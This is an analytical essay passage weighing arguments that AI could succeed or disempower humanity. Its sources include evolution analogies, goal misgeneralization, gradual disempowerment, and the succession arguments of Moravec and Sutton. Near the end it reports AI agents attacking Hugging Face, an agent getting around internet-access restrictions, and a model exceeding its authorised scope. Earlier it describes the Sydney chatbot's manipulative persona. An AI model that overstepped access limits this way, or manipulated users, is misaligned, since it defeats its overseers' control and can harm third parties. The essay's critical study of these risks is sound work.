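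Selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, yet few people today want above all to have as many descendants as possible. They want sweet food, sex and company, which used to go along with survival and reproduction. Artificial sweeteners and contraception now let people satisfy some of these wants without getting calories or having children. Developers adjust a model until it behaves well in training. By analogy, the model might acquire wants that produce good behaviour in training but different behaviour once it has more power and options. Yudkowsky's sunlight essay touches on the same idea when it traces Moon rockets back to selection for solving ancestral problems.

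The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to this analogy in 2023, before the book appeared. He argued that selection acts on genes, which only set up a brain and some built-in rewards. A person's values form later, as the brain learns from decades of experience, and selection cannot correct them. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will later act, and developers can inspect its behaviour and adjust it again. Pope also denied that modern people are ancient minds placed in a new environment. They grow up in the modern one, and someone who loves ice cream came to love it by eating it. He considers learning within one lifetime a better model of training than evolution is.

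Defenders of the analogy can reply that they need only one case in which strong selection for one result produced minds that wanted something else. Pope's distinction makes that case weaker evidence about AI, because the mismatch may have arisen from evolution shaping minds only indirectly, through genes. But AI training can also produce the wrong goal. It corrects behaviour, so it cannot favour the right goal over another that leads to the same behaviour in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. After they moved the coin, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go where the coin used to be.

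Learning within a lifetime is not very reassuring either. Parents reward and correct their children for years, yet many grow up to reject what their parents wanted for them.

The analogy shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not how likely or how large it would be in AI. Evolution's result was mixed. Most people still love their children, and there are eight billion humans, though birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to maintain the population. Experiments on trained systems, like the one with the coin, are better evidence than human history of what training does, but they have not shown that a trained system would have goals incompatible with human survival.

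### Does general intelligence help a species survive?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions the assumption behind most warnings about extinction, that greater intelligence is an advantage. He argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence, the ability to solve many kinds of problems, helps a species survive. It may even be a liability, and one that AI would share.

Much of Klotz's case rests on comparing how long different organisms have existed. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for over 450 million, 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for around three billion. But horseshoe crabs are a group of related species that have come and gone, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. If we count ancestors, the human lineage is as old as theirs. Klotz acknowledges that the comparison is also biased toward survivors, since it leaves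 out the many simple organisms that died out. His evidence does show that a lineage can last an extremely long time without general intelligence.

Klotz also treats mass extinctions as tests of whether intelligence helps species survive. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76 per cent of species disappeared. The survivors tended to be small animals with broad diets that could shelter in burrows or water, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. However, no species alive at the time had anything like human intelligence, so the disaster is evidence only about modest differences in brain size, not about how a species with telescopes and rockets would have done. Klotz concedes this, and calls the possibility that intelligence could prevent extinction the most compelling objection to his view.

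Evidence from living animals is mixed on whether larger brains help a species survive. A 2007 study that Klotz cites found that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates. A 2016 study found that mammals with larger brains are more at risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. A trait can therefore help individuals but endanger their species. But much of the danger to large mammals today comes from people, so the second finding may partly reflect how slow-breeding animals fare when a more intelligent species competes with them for land.

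Klotz claims that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the species that has it. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are examples of such threats, but life forms without intelligence can also destroy themselves. The infectious cancer of Tasmanian devils, for instance, would die out if it killed all the devils.

We also can't learn much from a single case about how large the danger is. If the risk of human extinction had been 1 in 100,000 every year, people would have had only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 300,000 years, so the natural risk was probably lower. But nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and people would have had the same 5 per cent chance of surviving that long even if the risk had been 3.7 per cent a year. Our survival so far therefore puts only a loose limit on the risk from dangers that intelligence has created,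 and no limit on the risk that AI might add.

Klotz uses this uncertainty to argue for caution. Most work on AI safety aims to give AI the right goals, but he argues that even a well-aligned general intelligence could create powers whose effects it could not predict or control. He wants people who build such systems to show that the risks are manageable. His argument assumes only that the long-term value of general intelligence is unknown, not that it is harmful on balance.

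Klotz's question is also separate from whether AI could displace people, because a population can eliminate its competitors and later die out itself. People exterminated the dodo and the passenger pigeon within a few centuries, which is far too short a time to show whether humans will outlive the horseshoe crab. If he is right about general intelligence, AI might eventually destroy itself, but this could happen long after it had taken the resources people needed.

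## Could humans survive but lose their influence?

Even if a rival left people the resources they need to avoid extinction, it could still take away their say over what happens. This outcome, human irrelevance, does not require AI systems to seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if each AI system did roughly what its owner asked, because companies, governments and individuals would all have reasons to replace people with machines.

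### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, for two reasons. First, people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Second, the systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit reduces the argument to the claim that civilisation serves people mostly because they are extremely useful to it.

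The economy is the clearest case. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them wages for it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI could do those other tasks too, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

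Workers might get little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks to nothing over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last of those tasks disappears.

Culture depends on people too, since an idea survives only if someone remembers and repeats it. But AI systems already influence which ideas people pass on, and could come to exchange ideas mainly with each other.

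Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the whole. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share would fall from 100 to 2 per cent. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs and could eventually go extinct.

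### A state that no longer needs its citizens

A hypothetical government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. It wants to ban an opposition movement, but it expects strikes and protests to cut what people pay by a quarter. The ban would cost it 20 billion, a fifth of its revenue. Thirty years later, AI does most of the work. Revenue has doubled to 200 billion, and only 20 billion of that comes from people. The same unrest would now cost the government 5 billion, or 2.5 per cent of its revenue.

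The government also needs people to enforce its orders. Soldiers with relatives in a crowd may refuse to fire on it, and an army that loses patience with the government can let it fall. Reliable military machines would remove both dangers. AI surveillance might identify the organisers before a crowd formed. Judges and officials often soften harsh laws when they apply them, and they would have fewer chances to do so if AI drafted and interpreted the law.

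Elections could continue throughout. The state might even seem to work better, with less crime and faster services. Voters could still remove the government, unless it had weakened the vote. The example shows that a government would lose less by weakening the vote, not that it would do so.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, one that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Rentier governments can often ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one. It still needs Norwegians as workers and soldiers, though, so its experience tests only part of the theory.

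### How one loss leads to another

A healthy state could respond to a failing economy by taxing the companies that own AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would keep people fed, but they point out that it would shift power from citizens to the state. Citizens who once financed the state would depend on it for money just as it came to need them less, and the payments would last only as long as the state was willing to make them.

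Other remedies have the same weakness. A state that protects people from machine-made propaganda has to decide what counts as propaganda, which gives it more control over what people hear. Giving voters more direct power would restrain the state, but it would also make it easier for anyone who used AI to sway voters to capture the government. Companies can also spend some of their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

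These are reasons to expect that trouble in one system could spread to the others, but they don't show how fast it would spread or whether repairs would usually fail. People also depend on the state for public pensions, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut them.

### Institutions as what evolves

The argument treats practices and institutions, rather than AI systems, as the variants that spread or disappear, so it is about cultural evolution. Some cultural variants, such as recipes and currencies, help the people who adopt them, while others exploit them. Until now the harm has been limited because a practice that ruined a community tended to vanish when that community lost out to its neighbours. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point. Culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but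 it would no longer have to if AI did the work.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a cultural variant that suits machines. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies now slip into a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage. It still depended on people, whose fascination made it famous, but it also spread because language models reproduce it so easily.

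Companies also fit Lewontin's three conditions, at least roughly. They differ in how many decisions they leave to AI, and they keep their routines from year to year and copy those of rivals. If companies that delegate more earn more, they will grow at the expense of the rest. States compete in a similar way over armies and economic output. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 study of states by MacInnes and others, which found that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

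Hendrycks predicts that selection will make AI systems selfish, but this argument doesn't depend on that. Even if AI systems were perfectly docile, a way of running a company that leaves people out would still spread. Most of what Boudry and Friederich say about domestication therefore doesn't undermine the argument. Its problem is that selection among institutions is often weak. There are only about 200 states, and they rarely cease to exist. Most changes in government therefore come from imitation and deliberate choice, and people who choose what to imitate can also reject a practice.

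### When competition removes what people value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) what would happen if such competition continued for a very long time. To challenge the assumption that evolution leads towards more worthwhile forms of life, he described two futures in which intelligence keeps growing but everything people care about disappears.

In one scenario, people have copied their minds onto computers. They work more efficiently by handing over parts of their thinking to standard software modules, as a company hires an outside accountant. Those who hand over more do better. Eventually only modules trading with one another remain. Their economy is enormously productive, but perhaps none of them is conscious, in which case nobody enjoys what it produces.

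In the other scenario, minds may still be conscious, but they do nothing except work. Humour, music, play and love take time, but they may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, partly as displays of health and skill that were hard to fake. Future minds might be able to prove their abilities to one another with less effort, and those that gave up these activities would then have an advantage.

Bostrom concluded that if evolution did tend this way, only coordinated control could prevent the outcome, because a group that kept its music while others gave theirs up would gradually lose ground. He proposed a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could change which entities succeed, for example by taxing joyless ones and subsidising the rest.

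One of the argument's conditions is quite uncertain, because nobody knows whether consciousness puts a mind at any disadvantage. If efficient thinking always brings consciousness with it, selection cannot remove consciousness without also removing efficient thinking.

A declining share of the population can also take a long time to become a serious problem. Suppose two populations start at the same size, and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other, which spends more on music, grows by 1.8 per cent. After 500 years, the musical population has fallen to 27 per cent of the total, but it has also grown to more than 7,000 times its original size. Its members are in danger only when there is nothing left to expand into and the others can take what it has.

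Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a broader version of the case in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrificed their children. Alexander uses the name for any competition in which people can gain an edge by giving up something they value. Once everyone has given it up, nobody has an edge and the thing they valued is gone. In one of his examples, rats on an island make art. When food runs short, some of them give up art to spend more time foraging. They leave more offspring, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

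Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already reduced human life to bare survival, as it did for the rats. Resources are unusually plentiful now. Bodies have limits, so an employer who never lets workers sleep gets less out of them. Companies and politicians often compete by giving people what they want. And people can agree on rules and enforce them. He expects technology to weaken each of these. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough to keep them, but it would lose that reason if a robot could pick the coffee.

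Kulveit and colleagues make much the same point about coffee and wages, but the remedies differ. Alexander hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition, like one version of Bostrom's singleton. He compares it to a monarch who has won every contest and so doesn't need to sacrifice anything. Real monarchs, though, depend on generals and officials who can overthrow them. Kulveit and colleagues think people have been protected so far because their rulers need them. A ruler with no rivals and an AI army would be free of competition but would not need its subjects, so how it treated them would depend on its values.

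*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that niceness could win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. A little generosity can change a competition, as when some customers pay extra for coffee from a plantation that treats its pickers well. But whoever makes the decisions has to be generous, so people's generosity would have less effect if companies left their buying to software that compared only price and quality.

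### Would ownership and law protect people?

On one view, people could lose their jobs but keep their property, and live on investment income while AI systems work for them. Someone with shares in an AI company receives dividends whether or not anyone needs their work, and the law would have to change before an AI system could own the company. Comparative advantage might also preserve some paid work, although it would not protect people's property from seizure.

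In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), a reply cited by Kulveit and colleagues, Millidge argues that people who own today's assets could be overtaken, as the English landed aristocracy was. At the start of the industrial revolution, the aristocracy owned most of the land and dominated Parliament. Within a few generations it had lost much of its power to entrepreneurs, because the new wealth came from sources other than land.

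Many aristocrats stayed rich after entrepreneurs overtook them, and they lost power without anyone having to confiscate their estates. Their decline illustrates relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. However, the entrepreneurs were humans who lived under the same laws and wanted those laws to protect their own property. AI systems that controlled most of the economy might have no such reason to respect human property rights.

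Children are a more awkward case for Kulveit and colleagues. They cannot vote, and in rich countries they do very little paid work because governments have banned most child labour. If protection depended on usefulness, children should have lost it as they stopped earning, but instead they gained schools and medical care. States' interest in having educated workers later could explain this, but it doesn't explain why people also protect children with severe disabilities who will never work. All these children are protected because people with power care about them, which shows that people can be safe without being useful. If AI did all the work, adults would also need somebody powerful who cared about them.

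### Could AI represent people's interests?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to speak for individuals and keep up with negotiations that move too fast for people. A delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight and tell its client which clause would take away their pension. If developers learned to make AI systems faithful to the people they serve, the argument goes, each person would have a capable advocate.

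AI systems that served each client faithfully would not by themselves solve the problem. A system that advises a company well may recommend replacing its staff, and if a thousand companies take the same advice, their customers can be left without wages. Delegates are limited in a similar way, because a delegate has little to bargain with when its client has no job, no assets and a vote that no longer matters. They would be most useful early on, while people still had influence to defend.

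Commenters on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagree about how much technical success would achieve. One says that current technical plans are necessary but would not be enough, and that nobody knows what to do next even if they succeed. Another replies that systems could be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. Corrigibility would make it easier to reverse a mistake, but someone would still have to want to reverse it, and a company that switched off its best systems would lose business to a competitor that did not.

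### Can people design institutions to keep their influence?

Kulveit and colleagues write that governments could require that people, not AI systems, make certain decisions, limit what AI systems may own, tax AI revenue to pay for human work, and insist that AI-written laws remain understandable to people. They expect the measures that limit AI's influence to serve mainly as stopgaps. Each of these limits gives up something valuable, so anyone who evades it gains, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind the others. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

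AI developers describe the same pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, and that it says a pause by one laboratory alone would only change which laboratory leads. A company has an interest in saying this because it gives the company an excuse to continue development. Still, countries have restricted child labour and built welfare states despite competition, and these policies made some of them stronger. Rules that keep people influential would last longest if they also had some practical benefit, as human review does when it catches expensive errors.

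Two criticisms are about the paper's assumptions rather than its remedies. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the framework relies on today's institutions being healthy enough to notice and correct their own failures. If public understanding has already deteriorated too far, people might not recognise the problem or be able to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues never claim that present institutions satisfy people completely, but most of their proposals need a working government to carry them out, so the criticism does affect those proposals.

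*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their place in society. That assumption may not hold, because AI companies need customers, investors, electricity and political permission. A society with mass unemployment might supply less of all four, and angry voters could block new data centres while their votes still counted. Such an interruption could give people time to change the rules, though less time if AI companies had by then become each other's main customers.

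Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. A commenter on the forum page for *Gradual Disempowerment* put the chance of gradual disempowerment, or of extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, at about 40 per cent. These estimates are for different outcomes, and neither is based on a model or a record of past cases.

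### What can anyone measure now?

The available data mostly show which tasks AI performs. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (February 2025) reported an early analysis of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. In 57 per cent of uses Claude worked alongside a person, and in 43 per cent it did the task directly. Over a third of the queries concerned computing and mathematics, mainly software engineering, so the sample represents programmers better than nurses or builders. Anthropic's Jack Clark warned that the line between delegating a task and working on it together is subtle.

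In January, Anthropic (2026) added further measures, including how often Claude succeeds. It found that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a person longer. Accounting for success rates changes which jobs look exposed. An occupation may consist of tasks that people often bring to Claude and still be hard to automate, because Claude fails at the important ones. In other occupations, including data entry, Claude can do a large part of the work.

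AI use has gone furthest in the companies that build it. Anthropic says that Claude now writes most of the company's code. The Next Web gives the share as 80 per cent, while The Decoder's headline is *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. These are Anthropic's own figures about its own product, and people there still review the code.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that overall employment had continued to grow, but that workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had seen a 13 per cent relative decline in employment. The decline is consistent with AI doing the simpler work that companies used to give to beginners. It could also reflect what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms stop training people for tasks they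 expect to automate. If so, people could lose skills before AI was able to replace them. Because the study compares groups of workers, it cannot settle which explanation is right or rule out causes other than AI.

### Why a replaced task is not yet lost influence

People can hand over most of the work and still make the decisions. A prime minister who has never written her own speeches can still decide their content, and an engineer who no longer types code may decide more than before, because she can try ten designs in the time one used to take. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck. If writing code once took 80 per cent of the time and review took 20, instant writing would make the whole process only five times as fast, and people would spend all their remaining time on review.

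Whether humans keep their influence in practice depends on how much attention they can give to the decisions they oversee. A reviewer who has to approve a thousand changes in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, though she would still be listed in the records as the person in charge. Pressure to speed up her work or drop it is the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

It also matters which people keep their influence. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder reports it, humans continue to set the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Humanity as a whole has not lost control, but the 9,900 people each company no longer needs can't slow it down by going on strike. If the same happened in the civil service and the army, most citizens would be in the same position as those in the imagined state.

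Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that come closer to capturing influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how complicated legislation has become. Another measure would be how often people overrule an AI recommendation. A low rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that nobody was checking them. An organisation could find out which by occasionally including a recommendation it knew to be bad and counting how many reviewers rejected it.

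## Is succession by AI inevitable?

Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of human influence as something people might still prevent, even if nobody has a good plan. Some researchers think people can't prevent succession by AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this from the 1970s onwards. The best-known defender of this view today is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning.

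### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that machines would equal human intelligence within forty years. In *The Universal Robot*, he explains that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture already holds far more information. Culture has so far needed people to carry it, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argues, culture could pass from one generation of them to the next without people.

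Moravec called succession by AI a "genetic takeover", because one carrier of heredity replaces another. A passage from *Mind Children*, quoted on organism.earth, describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Universal Robot*, machines run companies and do research, then move production into space and leave Earth to humans as a nature preserve, so he did not necessarily expect a violent end.

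Ten years before the book, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec had argued that competition between societies would lead people to let culture continue without them. He accepted that a sane person might want to delay machines that could replace them, but he thought societies that automate grow richer and expand at the expense of those that don't. In his view, if the United States alone halted technological development, it would soon lose out to the Soviet military or to its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would no longer matter.

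A country can sometimes give up a technology unilaterally without losing out. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. The United States was not defeated as a result, because it still had nuclear weapons and because biological weapons are hard to use in battle. Moravec's rule holds only for technologies that decide who wins. AI is more likely than biological weapons to be one of these, because it could help with almost any kind of work, including weapons design.

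Moravec thought a worldwide halt would take an "evil and unlikely miracle" and would almost certainly end in extinction, because a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would eventually strike a culture too weak to survive it. The danger is small on a human timescale. If the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 100,000 a year, as our survival for 300,000 years suggests, a century's delay would carry a risk of at most 0.1 per cent. People would also still have telescopes to detect asteroids and vaccines to protect against viruses. In 1995, according to Elon University, Moravec warned that most people would starve if technology went into reverse, but people can decline to build a new technology and still keep existing ones, such as tractors.

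### Sutton's four premises

Sutton gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, in Patel's *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. It has four premises:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will reach superintelligence.
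- Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", where augmented humans are people who have used AI to extend their abilities. Including them makes the conclusion easier to defend and less alarming. If people with brain implants ran the world in 2200, Sutton would have been right, even though AI had not taken over from humans. Turing Post quotes him as expecting enhanced humans first and AIs after them. The four premises don't establish this stronger claim, because the augmented humans might stay ahead of AIs. He also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that he would want any change to be voluntary.

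Sutton sets the argument in a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, he says, meaning that they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. A designer, by contrast, understands what they design and can change it deliberately. Once people have designed AI that can itself design, he expects design to replace replication as the source of most interesting things. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

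A series of past stages does not show that each stage had to lead to the next. Most known planets show no sign of life, so planets do not inevitably lead to life. Butler arranged nature in a similar series in 1863, but evolution has no goal that would carry it to the next stage.

Today's large models also don't fit Sutton's account well. Developers train them without fully understanding the result and then copy the file, so by his definition the models are closer to replicators than to designs. If Sutton is right about the future, natural selection might explain less of it than Müller and colleagues expect, because successors designed from scratch would inherit little from the AI systems that designed them.

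### Does limiting AI require a world government?

Sutton is right that no one governs the world, so Bostrom's remedy of coordinated control under a single agency is not available. But countries have made narrower agreements without such an agency. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. France and China refused to sign and continued testing above ground for years, but they eventually stopped too.

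The agreements on ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear tests had advantages that one on AI would lack. Companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals, but no safer product does everything that advanced AI might do. Governments could detect a nuclear explosion from far away, while a training run produces no similar signal. Still, training the most capable models takes enormous data centres and specialised chips that very few companies can make, and inspectors could count both.

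Diplomacy to limit AI has barely begun. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel does not restrict AI development, but limits could follow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, weeks before they signed a partial nuclear test ban.

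### Will researchers get past human intelligence?

Sutton says that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, but his argument requires only that they build it. Engineers can build things they do not understand, as they have with large language models. He considers those models a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. His own approach needs AI that can keep learning without forgetting what it knew. At MIT in May 2026, he said that the field had needed this for 40 years and that "we don't have it yet" (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). He is still optimistic enough to have cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

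Anyone who shares Sutton's opinion of language models should therefore be less confident that superintelligence is close than someone who disagrees with him, who can expect it before there is a theory of intelligence.

The claim that AI can surpass the human level has better support. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that the birth canal limited the size of human brains, while developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than the best human players. It would be a strange coincidence if the limits of the human body were also the limits of intelligence. But this shows only that developers could go further, and whether they do depends on what laboratories, investors and governments decide.

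### Does intelligence bring power?

Sutton gives Patel no argument for the premise that the most intelligent things gain resources and power. The premise is only loosely true of people. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck led a group of scientists from the atomic bomb project in urging the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They understood the weapon far better than the officials who commanded the air force and decided how to use it.

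Sutton could reply that two people differ far less in intelligence than a person and a superintelligence would, and that the gap between humans and gorillas did give humans power. In a 2023 debate with Sutton, which Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected to equating intelligence with dominance and said that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. He overstated the point about extermination, since humans wiped out the dodo and the passenger pigeon. Sutton answered that he too wanted to avoid dominance, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast that power will inevitably go to whoever is most intelligent.

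*Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* raises another objection by comparing advanced AI to corporations, which do things far beyond any individual's ability, seek power, and have goals that differ from humanity's. This causes problems, but so far people have been able to deal with them. The comparison is most reassuring for AI that still needs people, since corporations consist of employees and depend on customers.

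An AI's owners may also keep what it earns. A bank's trading software may outperform every trader in the building, but the profits go to the shareholders. For intelligence to bring power to AI itself, people would have to hand over control of its earnings or fail to keep control. Competition might well push them to hand it over, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, and a sufficiently capable system might take control without their consent. The premise that intelligence brings power is plausible as a tendency, but to support his claim that this is inevitable, Sutton would need to show that no arrangement of ownership and oversight could hold.

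### What does "eventually" say about this century?

In his 1978 essay, Moravec noted that evolution had taken about 300 million years for each of three steps, from the first neurons to worms, then to simple vertebrates, then to humans. Technology seemed to need only 30 years a step, with electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. By analogy, he expected truly smart machines by 2010. In 1988 he estimated forty years, and around 1998, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that robots would match human intelligence in less than fifty years. The wait had grown from 32 years to nearly 50. The later dates are still ahead and may turn out to be about right, but missing them would not disprove a prediction that has no date.

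Sutton does not say that succession is near. He has put the chance of something like artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. If AI has to reach that level before it can succeed humans, his estimate puts the chance of succession by 2040 at no more than one in two. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he suggests that superintelligent agents would take several decades.

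Claims that something will happen "eventually" are appealing because anything with a steady chance of happening will happen if we wait long enough. Suppose that an agreement not to build superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance of collapse is 0.1 per cent, the agreement has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Both agreements will almost certainly fail in the end, but the difference between them matters greatly to anyone alive today.

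Even the long-run claim fails if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the chance of collapse started at 1 per cent a year and fell steadily, halving every ten years as inspections improved, the agreement would have only about a 14 per cent chance of ever collapsing.

### Have developers held back?

Moravec's argument implies that competitors will not hold back for long. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

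The American government has shown little interest in limiting AI. In September, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month, he promised not to hold the technology back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*.

Yet developers did pause some work that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported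 that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

So a leading developer can tolerate a delay, at least for weeks. It is much less clear that competitors can hold back together. OpenAI stopped because of its own incidents and test results, so its rivals did not have the same reasons to stop. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's wider pause.

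Some AI executives now want companies to slow down together. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that, according to the news agency ANI. This shared commitment does not require either company to slow down. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

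### When a prediction affects the outcome

Developers may race because they expect one another to race. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. If *p* is the chance that the other will pause, the expected payoff is 3*p* from pausing and 1 + *p* from racing, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. Two developers that trust each other to pause will therefore both pause, but they will both race if hearing that nobody can stop the race convinces each that the other will race.

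If racing alone were worth 4, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the developers would need an enforceable agreement because trust would not be enough. Nobody knows which game the real companies are playing. Anthropic's revised policy makes a pause depend partly on its lead, and Altman offered to match a rival's commitment, so both have at least presented their choices as depending on what others do. If their choices do depend on that, persuading them that succession is inevitable would make it more likely.

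Sutton's advice has a similar effect. BetaKit reports that he urges people to resist centralised control, and that he counts letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power and efforts to align AI with people's goals as moves towards it. The more people follow this advice, the truer his first premise becomes. He can defend the advice without contradicting himself, because he fears that a central authority would abuse its power, which it might do whether or not it could stop succession. But this is an argument about which policy is better, and the claim that succession is inevitable does not strengthen it.

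In the preview of his later book, Moravec called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", then said that people ought to give them every advantage and bow out when people can no longer contribute. Even if the forecast is right, it does not follow that people should take this advice or welcome succession. Everyone will die eventually, but doctors don't treat this as a reason to let their patients die today. Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly, so people would still have a great deal to decide even if he is right that it must come. Moravec made a similar point at the end of *Mind Children*, where he wrote that evolution is blind to the future, but people have acquired partial sight and can choose goals for themselves.

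## Would it be good for AI to succeed humanity?

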